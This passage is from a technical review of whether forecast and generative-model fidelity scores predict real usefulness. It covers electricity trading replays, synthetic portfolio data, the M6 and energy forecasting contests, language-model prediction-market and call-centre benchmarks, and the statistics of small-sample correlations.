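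Suppose the price in the cheap hour is normally distributed around 50 and the price in the expensive hour around 100. Both prices have a standard deviation of 10, they are independent, and there are no losses or running costs. With the 50% setting and a perfect forecast, the trader buys at up to 56.7 and sells at no less than 93.3. Each limit is met 75% of the time, so the trade goes ahead on 56% of days. The average profit on those days is about 58, or 33 over all days.

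If the forecast wrongly doubles the standard deviation to 20, the limits move out to 63.5 and 86.5, and the trade goes ahead on 83% of days. The average profit per trade falls to about 54, but the average over all days rises to 44. This forecast earns a third more than the correct one, although its CRPS is worse. Without any limits, the trader would have made 50 a day on average.

In Lipiecki and Weron's replay, looser limits never reduced total profit for any model in any country. A model with price distributions that were too wide would have had looser limits, and so an advantage. Across the strategies for which they report the number of trades by TabPFN-3 and DDNN, the highest count under price limits was DDNN's, in Germany at the 80% setting. Wider distributions may partly explain why DDNN overtook more accurate models as the limits became stricter. Overstating the uncertainty doesn't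 always increase profit, because looser limits let in too many losing trades when the gap between the two prices is small and prices vary a lot.

The rule also does not account for how the two hours' prices move together. If both hours tend to be expensive on the same days, the trade is less risky, because a high purchase price usually comes with a high selling price. But the chance that both prices meet their limits also falls, so the trader misses profitable and relatively safe trades.

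Even the profit of a trader without limits doesn't test a whole forecast. The owner of a battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another only needs to know the cheapest and most expensive hours of the day. A forecast that correctly identifies those hours brings the same profit even if it is far off in the other 22. Hirsch and Ziel show that such a forecast can fail badly with a battery that takes two or four hours to charge. A value-equivalent world model can be similarly unreliable for tasks other than the one it was built for.

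### Profit from underestimating risk

Hirsch and Ziel then replayed five years of German prices, from the end of 2018 to 2023, with seven forecasting models. This time an optimiser chose the bids using many simulated days of prices drawn from each model's forecast, rather than percentiles, so it could account for how prices in different hours move together.

When the trader wanted only to maximize expected profit, the same group of regression models had the best fidelity scores and the highest profits. These models forecast a full distribution of prices for each hour.

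The results were different for a cautious trader, who chooses the bids with the best average result over the worst 10% of simulated days. The forecast also gives this trader a warning threshold, a daily return that actual returns should fall below on only 10% of days. The table shows how often they did.

| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Days below the 10% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random past days (climatology) | 56.3 | 291.1 | 6–7% |
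| Linear model, resampled past errors | 13.5 | 79.2 | 32–33% |
| Linear model, normal errors | 13.2 | 77.3 | about 22% |
| Distribution model, hours independent | 10.8 | 65.0 | 22–25% |
| Distribution model, hours linked | 10.8 | 62.7 | 16–19% |

(The caption of the published table gives the signs of these deviations the other way round, but a rate can't be 22 points below 10%.)

The linear model with resampled errors made the most money for the cautious trader, but its results fell below the line more than three times as often as they should have. It probably earned more because it underestimated the risk, which led the trader to accept trades they would otherwise have refused. If a replay measured only total profit, this model would look like the best choice for someone who wanted to avoid those losses. CRPS and the energy score don't reveal the problem either, since the two linear models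 score almost equally on both.

The last two models in the table also have the same CRPS, because CRPS scores each hour separately and their hourly forecasts are identical. Their energy scores, which cover all 24 hours together, differ by less than 4%. Yet linking the hours brought the share of bad days noticeably closer to 10%.

Climatology uses random past days as its forecast for tomorrow, and it had by far the worst CRPS. Its cautious bids made low but steady profits, so its ratio of average profit to variability was surprisingly high. Hirsch and Ziel also had the other models forecast the risk of each model's bids. Climatology often forecast the risk of the linear models' bids better than the linear models did, especially for the most cautious traders. The distribution models, which had the best fidelity scores, still did best on this test overall, and the reversals occurred among the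 weaker models.

The rules of the replay also affect these comparisons. When the cautious trader could make several trades a day instead of one, profits rose most for climatology and for the model with independent hours. Spreading trades over several hours reduces risk even if the forecast doesn't capture how the hours are linked. A replay with one trade a day therefore overstates the better models' advantage for a trader who can make several.

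### Choosing a model by its recent scores

A trading company usually has several forecasting models and must choose one for the next day. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, replayed this choice on German prices from 2015 to 2023. Each day, they picked whichever of nine models had scored best on a given metric over the previous 30 days and used its forecast for battery trades with price limits. They repeated this with six metrics and compared average profit per megawatt-hour.

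Four of the metrics used the pinball loss, which scores a forecast percentile and gives CRPS when averaged over all percentiles and doubled. The other two used coverage, the share of prices that fall inside the forecast's range. Coverage in the two trading hours only did best at almost every limit setting. It records whether the price was below the trader's limit in the buying hour and above it in the selling hour, that is, whether both trades would have gone ahead.

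This metric measures the event that the strategy depends on. If only one of the two trades goes ahead, the battery ends the day full or empty, and the trader has to make up for it the next day at whatever price the auction sets, so completing both trades is valuable in itself. The result fits the earlier findings on logistic regression and edited images, where the best metrics measured what the task used. But the metric also has the weakness that Hirsch and Ziel identified, because forecasts that are too wide make both trades more likely to go ahead.

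Among the pinball metrics, the one averaged over all hours and percentiles did best, ahead of those limited to the hours and percentiles the trader used. Noise is a likely reason, since over 30 days the broad metric averages 71,280 values (30 days × 24 hours × 99 percentiles) and the narrow one averages 60. A metric that fits the decision more closely can be a worse guide if it uses too little data.

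### Generated returns for portfolios

Investors could use a generator of stock returns to create many artificial histories and choose a portfolio that does well across them. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, give theoretical reasons to expect trouble when the generator is trained only for realism.

The standard method for choosing a portfolio maximizes expected return at a given level of risk. One can describe the movements of many stocks as a sum of independent components. The largest is usually the market as a whole, and the smallest are differences between similar stocks that rarely move apart. The best portfolio holds each component in proportion to its expected return divided by its variance. If two components have the same expected return but variances of 100 and 1, the portfolio holds 100 times as much of the second.

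Generators tend to learn in the opposite order. Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem for the simple case of normally distributed returns and a linear generator with fewer random inputs than there are stocks. In that case, training the generator to minimise the Wasserstein-2 distance makes it reproduce the components with the most variance and drop the rest.

Two generators at the same distance from the truth can lead to very different portfolios, as the two components above show. The market component has a standard deviation of 10, and the small component has a standard deviation of 1. A generator that gives the market component a standard deviation of 9.71 has a squared Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.086 from the truth, and the investor's holding of that component is about 6% too large. A generator that instead gives the small component half its true variance, a standard deviation of 0.71, has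 the same distance but doubles the holding of that component. Because the small component makes up nearly the whole portfolio, the investor then carries about twice the intended risk.

Errors in the direction of a component, meaning which stocks it combines, grow in the same way. Cetingoz and Lehalle derive how much the portfolio changes when a component is tilted slightly towards the market. If the market has a variance of 100 and expected returns are equal, the same tilt causes a squared change in the portfolio about 9,800 times as large for a component with a variance of 1 as for one with a variance of 50.

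As with generated patient records, producing more data doesn't remove the generator's error. Thirty years of daily prices provide only about 7,500 observations for modelling thousands of companies, so that error can be large. If it is larger than the investor can tolerate, the chance of an acceptable estimate falls towards zero as the generated sample grows.

The theorem covers a much simpler generator than the ones in use. The derivations don't estimate how much money a real investor would lose, but they do show what to check. A metric that rescaled each component by its own variance would weight an error in the smallest component as heavily as one in the market component. Cetingoz and Lehalle build a generator for US stocks with this problem in mind. They propose judging such generators partly by whether known trading strategies have the same balance of return and risk on the generated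 data as on real data.

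## Contests that score an entrant's forecasts and its decisions

A replay sets the action by formula, so it can't show whether the forecasters would have chosen well themselves. In some contests, each entrant submits both a forecast and a decision, and the organisers score them separately. An entrant can then fail by forecasting poorly or by making poor use of a good forecast.

### Plans for a simulated call centre

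*RehearsalBench* tests language models as managers of call centres at 14 fictional banks. A simulator built on real call records from 1999 calculates how long callers wait, how many hang up and what the staff cost. Each model made two attempts at each bank in late October 2026.

The model reads the bank's reports and chooses a plan, which can combine changes such as new shifts, an AI voice agent and staff coaching. The simulator then runs the plan and the bank's current operations on the same calls. The plan's value is the percentage of current operating costs it saves, where costs include a dollar amount for each repeat or lost contact. A plan that breaks the bank's minimum service requirement has a value of zero.

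Every model then starts a new conversation and forecasts the effects of the same list of changes, with an 80% interval for each effect. The score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the true effect falls outside it, so lower is better. If the interval runs from 2 to 6 seconds and the true effect is 7 seconds, the score is 4 + 10 = 14. A forecast of exactly zero would score 70, so the improvement over that baseline is 1 − 14/70, or 80%.

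| Model | Forecast improvement | Plan value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | between 5.3% and 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | between 5.3% and 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% | 5.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 55% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 0.0% |

The best forecaster also chose the most valuable plans, and Spearman's ρ between the forecast and plan-value rankings is at least 0.90. But the plan values of the top seven models are too close to separate reliably, although their forecast improvements range from 55% to 77%. DeepSeek forecast better than Qwen Flash, but their plans were worth the same.

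Luna forecast almost as well as Haiku and DeepSeek, but in 43% of its runs its plan cost more than changing nothing. Gemini Flash left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where a change would have helped. The forecast score reflects neither fault because it covers a fixed list of changes, not the plans the models designed. The best plans relied heavily on detailed changes to the staff roster. Astra made 46 changes per plan on average, and Luna made five.

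Some forecast errors also mattered little for the plan. Haiku's 80% intervals often contained only 11% to 50% of the true effects, which reduced its forecast improvement, but a planner can choose a good roster without accurate uncertainty estimates.

*RehearsalBench* also checked the forecasts against 33 real organisational changes. Across 12 models, the forecast rankings on the simulated banks and on the real changes had a rank correlation of 0.92. The plans ran only in the simulator, so their value in a working call centre is unknown.

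### A year of stock forecasts and portfolios

The M6 competition scored teams' forecasts and investment decisions on real market prices. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes twelve four-week rounds that began in March 2022. The organisers chose 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single stock. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets. They also submitted a portfolio, in which they could bet on an asset's price rising or falling.

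The forecast score was the ranked probability score, which works like CRPS for ordered categories. Lower scores are better, and giving each quintile a probability of 20% scores 0.16. The portfolio score was the information ratio, here the return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns.

Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 beat the equal-probability forecast and 47 beat a portfolio with equal amounts in every asset. Only 11 did both, about as many as expected if the two skills were unrelated (38 × 47/163 ≈ 11). Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecast and portfolio scores was 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.21.

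Makridakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 among the top fifth of teams by combined rank. Selecting teams by a combination of two scores can itself create a correlation between them, so this figure is weak evidence of a link.

#### Poor forecasts and poor use of good ones

The organisers then rebuilt the portfolios from each team's own forecasts, using a standard model of how risky the assets were and how they moved together to calculate the portfolio with the best expected ratio of return to risk. They aimed for the same level of risk as the team had taken, though the rebuilt portfolios often carried less. The table groups the submissions by how well the forecast ranking of the assets matched the ranking of their later returns.

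| Correlation of forecasts with later returns | Information ratio, team's portfolio | Information ratio, rebuilt portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Teams in the last two rows had good forecasts but used them poorly, and would have done much better by using them carefully. Teams in the first two rows had bad forecasts, and lost less by not following them closely than they would have by using them carefully.

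The teams' own portfolios also did better when their forecasts did. This can be true despite the correlation of 0.04 because the table uses the order of the assets in each four-week submission, while the correlation uses each team's ranked probability score over the whole year, which also penalizes overconfidence. A team that puts 100% on a single fifth for each asset must miss by no more than 0.8 places on average to match the equal-probability forecast, and random guesses miss by 1.6. A team could order the assets well enough to make money and still have a very poor forecast score. Much of the variation between four-week periods is also luck, which raises or lowers the forecast and portfolio results together and partly cancels out over a year.

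Makridakis and colleagues attribute the lack of a link between forecast accuracy and portfolio performance mainly to how the teams behaved. M6 gave separate prizes for forecasts and portfolios, so a team could concentrate on one. The organisers worked out which forecasts would have made each submitted portfolio the best choice. These implied forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the ones the team had submitted, and for a quarter of the submissions the correlation was −0.02 or lower. Most teams also took more risk than their accuracy justified, which added a large random component to their returns.

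The ten teams with the best portfolios had an average information ratio of 2.05, but portfolios rebuilt from their stated forecasts reached only 0.65. The organisers conclude that these teams may have been partly lucky. Many entries were also out of date, since only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round and 39 submitted just once.

### An energy contest in which the scores agreed

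*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that also had separate prizes for forecasting and trading, but whose two rankings agreed closely. From February to May 2024, teams forecast the next day's output of a British wind farm and a group of solar farms, and bid to sell that output in advance. Of the 66 teams, 24 finished.

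The forecast score was the average pinball loss over nine percentiles. The decision score was the revenue that each bid would have earned at real market prices. If a team sells x megawatt-hours in advance at price π_D and the farms produce y, the revenue is

$$R=x\,\pi_D+(y-x)\left(\pi_S-0.07\,(y-x)\right)$$

where π_S is the price for settling the difference between the sale and the actual output. The term with 0.07 reflects how a large surplus or shortfall moves that price against the seller. Suppose that y is 1,000, π_D is £60 and π_S is £67. Selling exactly 1,000 earns £60,000, while selling 950 and settling the other 50 earns £60,175. The best bid therefore depends on the two prices as well as the output.

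Excluding outliers and the weakest forecasters, each extra megawatt-hour of pinball loss was associated with £0.18 million less revenue (95% interval £0.11 to £0.25 million). Team SVK ranked first on both pinball loss and revenue. Eight entries were in the top ten on both, and Spearman's ρ between their two rankings was 0.86.

A team in this contest could sell the median of its own forecast, and the team Rnt usually did so and came second in revenue. The forecast was therefore a reasonable decision in itself, whereas an M6 team had to turn 500 probabilities into a portfolio. Three teams each gained more than £500,000 by departing from their median to exploit the gap between the two prices. Browell and colleagues equate that gain with a forecast improvement of more than 10%.

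An entrant that forecast the farms' output perfectly and sold exactly that amount would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than the winner. Perfect decisions, which also require knowing the prices, would have earned £105.2 million.

### Language models in prediction markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called Prophet Arena, which scores 23 versions of language models on 1,367 events from the market Kalshi that ended before 11 October 2025. About three quarters of them were in sports. Each model gives a probability for an event and receives a Brier score. A formula then bets $1 on the side to which the model gives a higher probability than the price implies, and the second score is the average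 payout per dollar.

GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best Brier score, 0.184, but came sixth on payout, with $0.94 per dollar. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on payout, with $0.98, but its Brier score ranked tenth in a table that includes the market price as a forecaster. No model broke even. Across the 23 versions, Spearman's ρ between the two rankings, each with the best model first, is about 0.15. Chance accounts for part of the mismatch, because the 95% interval for Opus's payout runs from $0.89 to $1.08 and overlaps those of most other models.

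Yang and colleagues explain the disagreement with an example in which an event has a true chance of 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is better than the 0.33 of a forecast of 90%. But the 45% forecast leads to a bet against the event, which loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on the event, which gains 10 cents. The price acts like the cost-to-loss ratio in the tent example.

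The models also see the market price before they answer, so a model can get a good Brier score by staying close to that price. The price itself came third on the Brier score and tenth on payout.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) shows that, in markets like Kalshi, a trader can expect to profit without being more accurate than the price. In a simple case, a trader with forecast p buys p − q contracts at price q, or bets against the event if the difference is negative. If o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit is

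$$(p-q)(o-q)=\tfrac12\left[(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2+(p-q)^2\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's, and the third is the squared disagreement between them. If the true chance is 60%, the price 50 cents and the forecast 70%, the price and the forecast are both off by 10 points, yet the trader makes 2 cents on average. In a real market, large trades move the price against the trader, which reduces the profit.

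In Prophet Arena a formula places the bets, so it resembles a replay more than a contest of decisions. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) includes a mode in which the language model sees the prices and its own position and decides for itself whether to buy, hold or sell. On the 144 questions scored from September 2026, every model tested was less accurate than the market. Changing the search service that supplied the news moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. A poor forecast can therefore come from poor information as well as poor reasoning.

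### Evidence from real use

Published evidence from systems in real use is scarce. M6 and the energy contest used real prices but no real trades. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Prediction Arena*, by giving six language models $10,000 each to trade with. Over 57 days from 12 January 2026, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On another market, Polymarket, where the models started trading on 9 February, the average loss was only 1.1%. The models could choose among all of Polymarket's questions but only from a fixed list on Kalshi.

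The paper lists accurate first predictions among the main causes of success, but it measures account value, profit and the share of winning trades, not the error in the models' probabilities. A model that won 70% of its trades may have forecast well, or it may have bought only near-certain contracts at high prices. The results therefore can't distinguish poor forecasts from poor trading.

A field test could separate them if it recorded each forecast before the decision, together with the action taken and the cost that followed. Researchers could then apply a fixed decision rule to the same forecasts and split the entrant's loss into two parts:

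$$C_{\text{actual}}-C_{\text{perfect}}=(C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{perfect}})+(C_{\text{actual}}-C_{\text{rule}})$$

C_actual is the cost of the entrant's own decisions, C_rule is the cost under the fixed rule, and C_perfect is the cost with perfect foresight. The first bracket is the loss from the forecasts, and the second is the loss from how the entrant used them. The second can be negative, as it was for the M6 teams with the worst forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for prediction markets that keeps archived forecasts fixed and tests the trading step separately.

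Like a replay, this calculation works only if the action doesn't change the outcome. If the action does change the outcome, a company sees only the results of the choice it made. *RehearsalBench* cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August. Nobody observed how many calls would have come in without the bot. To measure that, a test would have to assign the change at random to some call centres or some weeks, and record forecasts both with and without the change. It would also have to record when staff overrode the system, since otherwise their judgement would count as the model's.

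## Why the measured correlations differ so much

Published correlations between fidelity and usefulness range from strongly positive to strongly negative. A positive correlation here means that better fidelity goes with greater usefulness. The correlation is 0.96 for German prices in Lipiecki and Weron's battery replay, 0.36 for planning with world models in WorldArena, and −0.95 for the smallest patent collection in Yousefiramandi and Cooney's study. Some of this variation is unrelated to the metrics and comes from how many models a study compared, how precisely it measured their usefulness, how similar the models were, and which task it chose.

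### Too few models

A correlation r from a handful of models is imprecise. The usual way to find out how imprecise is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a number z with a roughly normal error:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of }z\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.36 and n = 6 models, Fisher's z is 0.377, with a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.577. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from −0.755 to 1.508, which corresponds to correlations from −0.64 to 0.91. This interval is only a rough guide because the calculation treats the models as a random sample from a larger population, which benchmark entries never are.

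WorldArena covers 14 models, but its planning test includes only six. Across those six, the correlation between a model's average on the 16 published video scores and its average success on the two planning tasks is 0.360, which matches the figure Shang and colleagues report. This correlation depends heavily on individual models. It rises to 0.83 without Genie Envisioner, which had by far the worst videos of the six but average planning success, and falls to 0.14 without WoW, the best planner.

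WorldArena's data also don't show that the same video score correlates more strongly with human ratings than with planning. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.825, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.94 if the ratings cover all 14 models. Its correlation with planning was 0.36, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Later work has nevertheless treated the 0.36 as settled. *Motubrain* (2026), which introduces a robot-control model of the same name, cites it as a sign of a well-known gap between how good a model's videos look and how useful they are for control. The model has the highest WorldArena video score in the paper's comparison and also the highest success rate, 95.8% over 50 simulated tasks.

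With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.36 would need 31 models.

### Noisy measures of usefulness

A success rate p from n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 trials and a rate of 20%, that is 4 percentage points. In WorldArena's bell-ringing task, five of the six planners succeeded in 19% to 21% of trials, and the sixth, TesserAct, in 35%. Any metric's correlation with success on this task therefore depends mostly on how it scores TesserAct relative to the other five.

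Even if the five planners were equally good, independent trials would produce results this close together only about once in 500 times. The trials may have shared starting positions, or the component that turns predicted video into robot movements may have produced the same movements whatever the video showed. In either case, the task hardly measured differences between these five world models.

Noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero. If V is the variance of the models' true success rates and e is the standard error of each measured rate, then on average

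$$r_{\text{measured}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+e^2}}$$

Suppose the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points around a mean of 20%. With 100 trials per model, a metric that predicted those rates perfectly would have a measured correlation of about 0.71. With ten trials per model, the standard error of each measured rate is 12.6 points, and the same metric would have a measured correlation of about 0.30.

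In WorldArena 2.0, Shang and colleagues tested world models on a real robot, both as planners and as sources of training data, with ten trials per task. Their intervals for the true success rate run from 0% to 28% for a model that never succeeded and from 24% to 76% for one that succeeded five times. Telling a true rate of 20% from one of 25% fairly reliably takes about 1,100 trials per model, which is hard to do with a physical robot.

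These intervals account only for chance variation between trials. Retraining a policy from a different random seed could change the result, but the reinforcement-learning part of WorldArena 2.0 trained each policy only once. It also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation episodes, which favours runs with a lucky checkpoint.

The fidelity score can be noisy too. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* computed FID for retinal cross-sections against only 50 real test images. FID needs the covariance of 2,048 features, and 50 images are too few to estimate it reliably. The weak correlation between FID and segmentation quality (τ = −0.14) may be partly due to this noise.

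### Comparing only the best models

A metric can separate bad models from good ones and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. Statisticians call the effect range restriction. If a metric has a correlation r with usefulness across all models, and a subset of models has scores that spread only u times as widely, the correlation within the subset is

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

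If the correlation across all models is r = 0.9, the metric accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in usefulness, and other causes account for 19%. In a subset where the metric's standard deviation is only u = 0.3 times as large, the metric's contribution falls to 0.3² × 81%, or 7.3% of the original variance, while other causes still contribute 19%. The metric therefore accounts for 7.3/26.3, or 28%, of the variance within the subset, which gives a correlation of √0.28, or 0.53. The formula assumes a linear relation with equal scatter everywhere.

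FID on ImageNet is now in this position. In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues scored 32 model versions on several metrics, including the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one in the features of a newer network, DINOv2. Excluding the four versions that were trained to lower a Fréchet distance directly, the correlation between FID and this nearest-image distance is 0.66 across the remaining 28, but −0.22 across the 15 of those with an FID below 2. FID varies about a fifth as much in this smaller group, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of 0.18. With only 15 models, the difference between 0.18 and −0.22 is within chance, so range restriction alone could explain why the agreement disappears.

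A developer comparing two models can get different results from FID and other metrics. Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2, 1.24 against 1.48, but is worse on every other metric in the comparison. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, 2.09 and 1.92, but their nearest-image distances are 76 and 58. Random variation in FID doesn't explain these disagreements, since its standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 0.08.

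FID leaves little room to separate the leading models. Vashist and colleagues found that 50,000 real training photographs scored 0.85, while random sets of 30,000 and 10,000 scored 1.37 and 4.13, so the number of images affects FID more in this range than most differences between leading models do. Training a generator on the metric can also push its FID below that of real photographs. One version of the generator JiT-H, trained on the Inception-based distance, reached an FID of 0.39, down from 1.65. Its nearest-image distance worsened from 57 to 62, though this may be partly because this version generates each image in one step instead of 99.

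These comparisons show that fidelity metrics stop agreeing with one another, but not that FID has stopped predicting usefulness, because none of them involves a downstream task. Still, FID can't be a good guide to both fidelity and usefulness if the two disagree. FID did fairly well on Simionescu and Costa's nine CIFAR-10 generators, but their FIDs ranged from 7 to 375. A developer choosing between models with FIDs of 1.5 and 1.7 shouldn't expect the metric to help as much.

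Conversely, adding very good or very bad entries raises a correlation. In WorldArena 2.0, Shang and colleagues checked whether policies trained with two different judges of success ranked in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.706 across the seven world models alone, and 0.846 when they added a baseline policy with no reinforcement learning and a policy trained in the true simulator. They note this inflation and treat the lower figure as the main one.

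### A different task, a different order

WorldArena's two planning tasks disagree with each other. TesserAct was the worst of the six planners at adjusting a bottle, with 1%, and the best at ringing a bell. Across the six, the correlation between the two tasks is −0.46. This limits what any metric could do. If two measures of usefulness have a correlation c with each other, no score can have a correlation above

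$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with both of them. For c = −0.46 the limit is 0.52. For recognition and navigation in World-in-World, which had a correlation of about 0.86, it is 0.96. A study that averages tasks which disagree has built a low ceiling into its result, whatever metric it tests. With six models the −0.46 is itself very uncertain, so noise may have produced much of the disagreement.

The kind of task also matters, even when the generators are the same. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated chest X-rays, reports a correlation of 0.77 between a model's FID rank and its rank on classification, and 0.78 for segmentation. The two rankings matched closely throughout for segmentation, but usefulness levelled off for classification, so models with worse images did nearly as well as the best. The paper's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that outlining an organ needs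 accurate fine texture, while recognising a disease can rely on the overall structure, which poorer generators also preserve. The amount of real data can also change how generators rank. In the patent study, the correlation changed sign as the number of real patents grew.

Part of a task result may not depend on the generator. In WorldArena 2.0, the component that chooses the robot's movements adjusted a bottle in 66% of attempts when it received true future images, 32% when it received none, and 33% when the images came in the wrong order. A perfect world model would therefore add 34 points over no world model, and the scores of imperfect ones can differ only within that range.

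The real data and the feature network also affect correlations. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) compared fidelity metrics with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, which is relevant to downstream utility only by analogy. One metric, computed on DINOv3 features, had a correlation of 0.94 on bedroom photographs, 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet, and no significant correlation on faces. With about ten generated sets per dataset, the intervals for 0.94 and 0.67 overlap. Part of the variation arose because, in spaces with many dimensions, a few points become near neighbours of a great many others, so metrics that count neighbours overstate how closely generated images resemble real ones. Correcting for this raised the ImageNet correlation from 0.67 to 0.82.

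### A protocol for leaderboard winners

Rankings can differ for many reasons, so someone who sees that the best forecaster isn't the most useful one needs a way to tell a real problem from an accident. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, proposes a sequence of checks. The evaluator first fixes how forecasts become actions, for example by sending alerts for the 249 highest risks each hour, and the penalty for each change of action. The evaluator then compares the forecaster with the best score to the one that does best in use.

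A mismatch counts as a certified failure only if it passes every check. The two winners must agree when changing actions carries no penalty and disagree when it does. The result must still hold when near-ties count as ties, the loss from using the forecast winner must be clearly above zero, and the pattern must recur across enough repetitions.

In a set of hourly traffic forecasts, the forecaster that reacted fastest to recent data had the best score and was also the most useful when changing an alert carried no penalty. When each change was penalized, that forecaster's alerts switched too often, and a smoother forecaster did better in all 100 repetitions.

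Kim also ran the checks on 362 combinations of data, decision rule and switching cost, covering bike rentals, electricity, air quality, taxis and other subjects. In 155 of them, the best forecaster wasn't the most useful one, and none of those 155 passed the checks.

| Reason for stopping | Mismatches stopped |
|---|---|
| The winners already differed, or couldn't be compared, when changes were free | 96 |
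| The result depended on a near-tie | 2 |
| The loss wasn't clearly above zero | 32 |
| The pattern didn't recur often enough | 25 |

The protocol certifies only failures, so it doesn't measure how often winners were fit for use, and Kim warns that an uncertified mismatch isn't necessarily safe. The closest figure to a pass rate is the 57% of combinations (207) in which the best forecaster was also the most useful. That is well above chance: when Kim shuffled the winners at random, there were typically about 276 mismatches, or 24% agreement. Forecast scores were informative about usefulness here, but Kim did not choose the combinations to estimate a general rate, and many share the same data.

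The 96 in the first row deserve more attention than they get in the protocol. Kim sets them aside because the aim is to find failures caused by switching costs. But in these 96, the forecaster with the best score isn't the most useful even without switching costs, which is the gap between fidelity and utility. The other 59 are closer to what we would expect from the noise calculations. Replication was the main obstacle even for real failures. Kim's traffic example passed with 30 repetitions but not with 20 or fewer. Few comparisons between generators have close to 30 independent training runs.

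### Which disagreements survive

The table applies Fisher's calculation to several results. For rank correlations the intervals are approximate.

| Comparison | Number compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| German battery trading, no price limits | 11 models | 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| German battery trading, strict limits | 11 models | 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.91 |
| WorldArena, generated training data | 6 models | 0.60 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
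| WorldArena, planning | 6 models | 0.36 | −0.64 to 0.91 |
| Prophet Arena, payout per dollar | 23 model versions | 0.15 | −0.28 to 0.53 |
| M6, forecasts and portfolios | 138 teams | 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.21 |
| CausalNav, cartpole | 10 training runs | −0.71 | −0.93 to −0.15 |
| Patents, 165 real examples | 14 generated sets | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.85 |

The two WorldArena results are compatible with the battery results and every other row except the patents, and they are weak evidence for either a strong link or no link. The same is true of the non-significant diffusion results on retinal images, which are based on seven versions each.

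Chance may explain some of the difference between the battery replay and M6 correlations, since a year of portfolio returns is largely luck, but the difference is too large to be chance alone. The rest probably comes from how the trades were chosen, because a formula placed the battery trades while the M6 teams often ignored their own forecasts.

Negative correlations are harder to explain than weak ones, because noise and a narrow range weaken a correlation but reverse it only by chance in a small sample. Two of the negative correlations have other explanations. In the patent study, the less faithful sets were also dozens of times larger. In CausalNav, the model's advice couldn't change the controller's actions.

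The StyleGAN3 reversal on retinal images has no such explanation. FID varied widely over the ten checkpoints, and a reversal this consistent would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But FID fell steadily during the single training run, so anything else that changed during training could be the cause. Repeating the run would show whether the reversal comes from the metric or from that run.

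Ravuri and Vinyals found their reversal at two image sizes, with a different competitor to BigGAN-deep each time. The gaps in accuracy were much larger than the measurement error on ImageNet's test photographs. Noise doesn't explain a smaller case from WorldArena 2.0 either, the touch test in which structural similarity ranked Genie Envisioner above Vidar. The 95% intervals for their success rates at inserting the connector don't overlap (0% to 28% for Genie Envisioner, 40% to 89% for Vidar). A measure of whether the models predicted the moments of contact correctly ranked all three in the order of their success, with scores of 97.2% for Wan2.2, 95.3% for Vidar and 87.6% for Genie Envisioner.

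Studies that find a gap may also be more likely to be written up, because it is more interesting to show that the standard metric fails than that it works. Small studies would often find a gap by chance. If the true correlation were 0.6, about three in ten studies with six models would find 0.36 or less, and about one in nine would find a negative correlation. WorldArena reports its gap in the abstract, whereas CheXGenBench reports its strong positive correlations in an appendix. Two papers can't establish a pattern, and the suspicion is based on incentives and arithmetic, not on a count of unpublished studies. Researchers could remove this suspicion by choosing the models, metrics and tasks before seeing any results, as Kim did for the 362 combinations, and publishing all the results.

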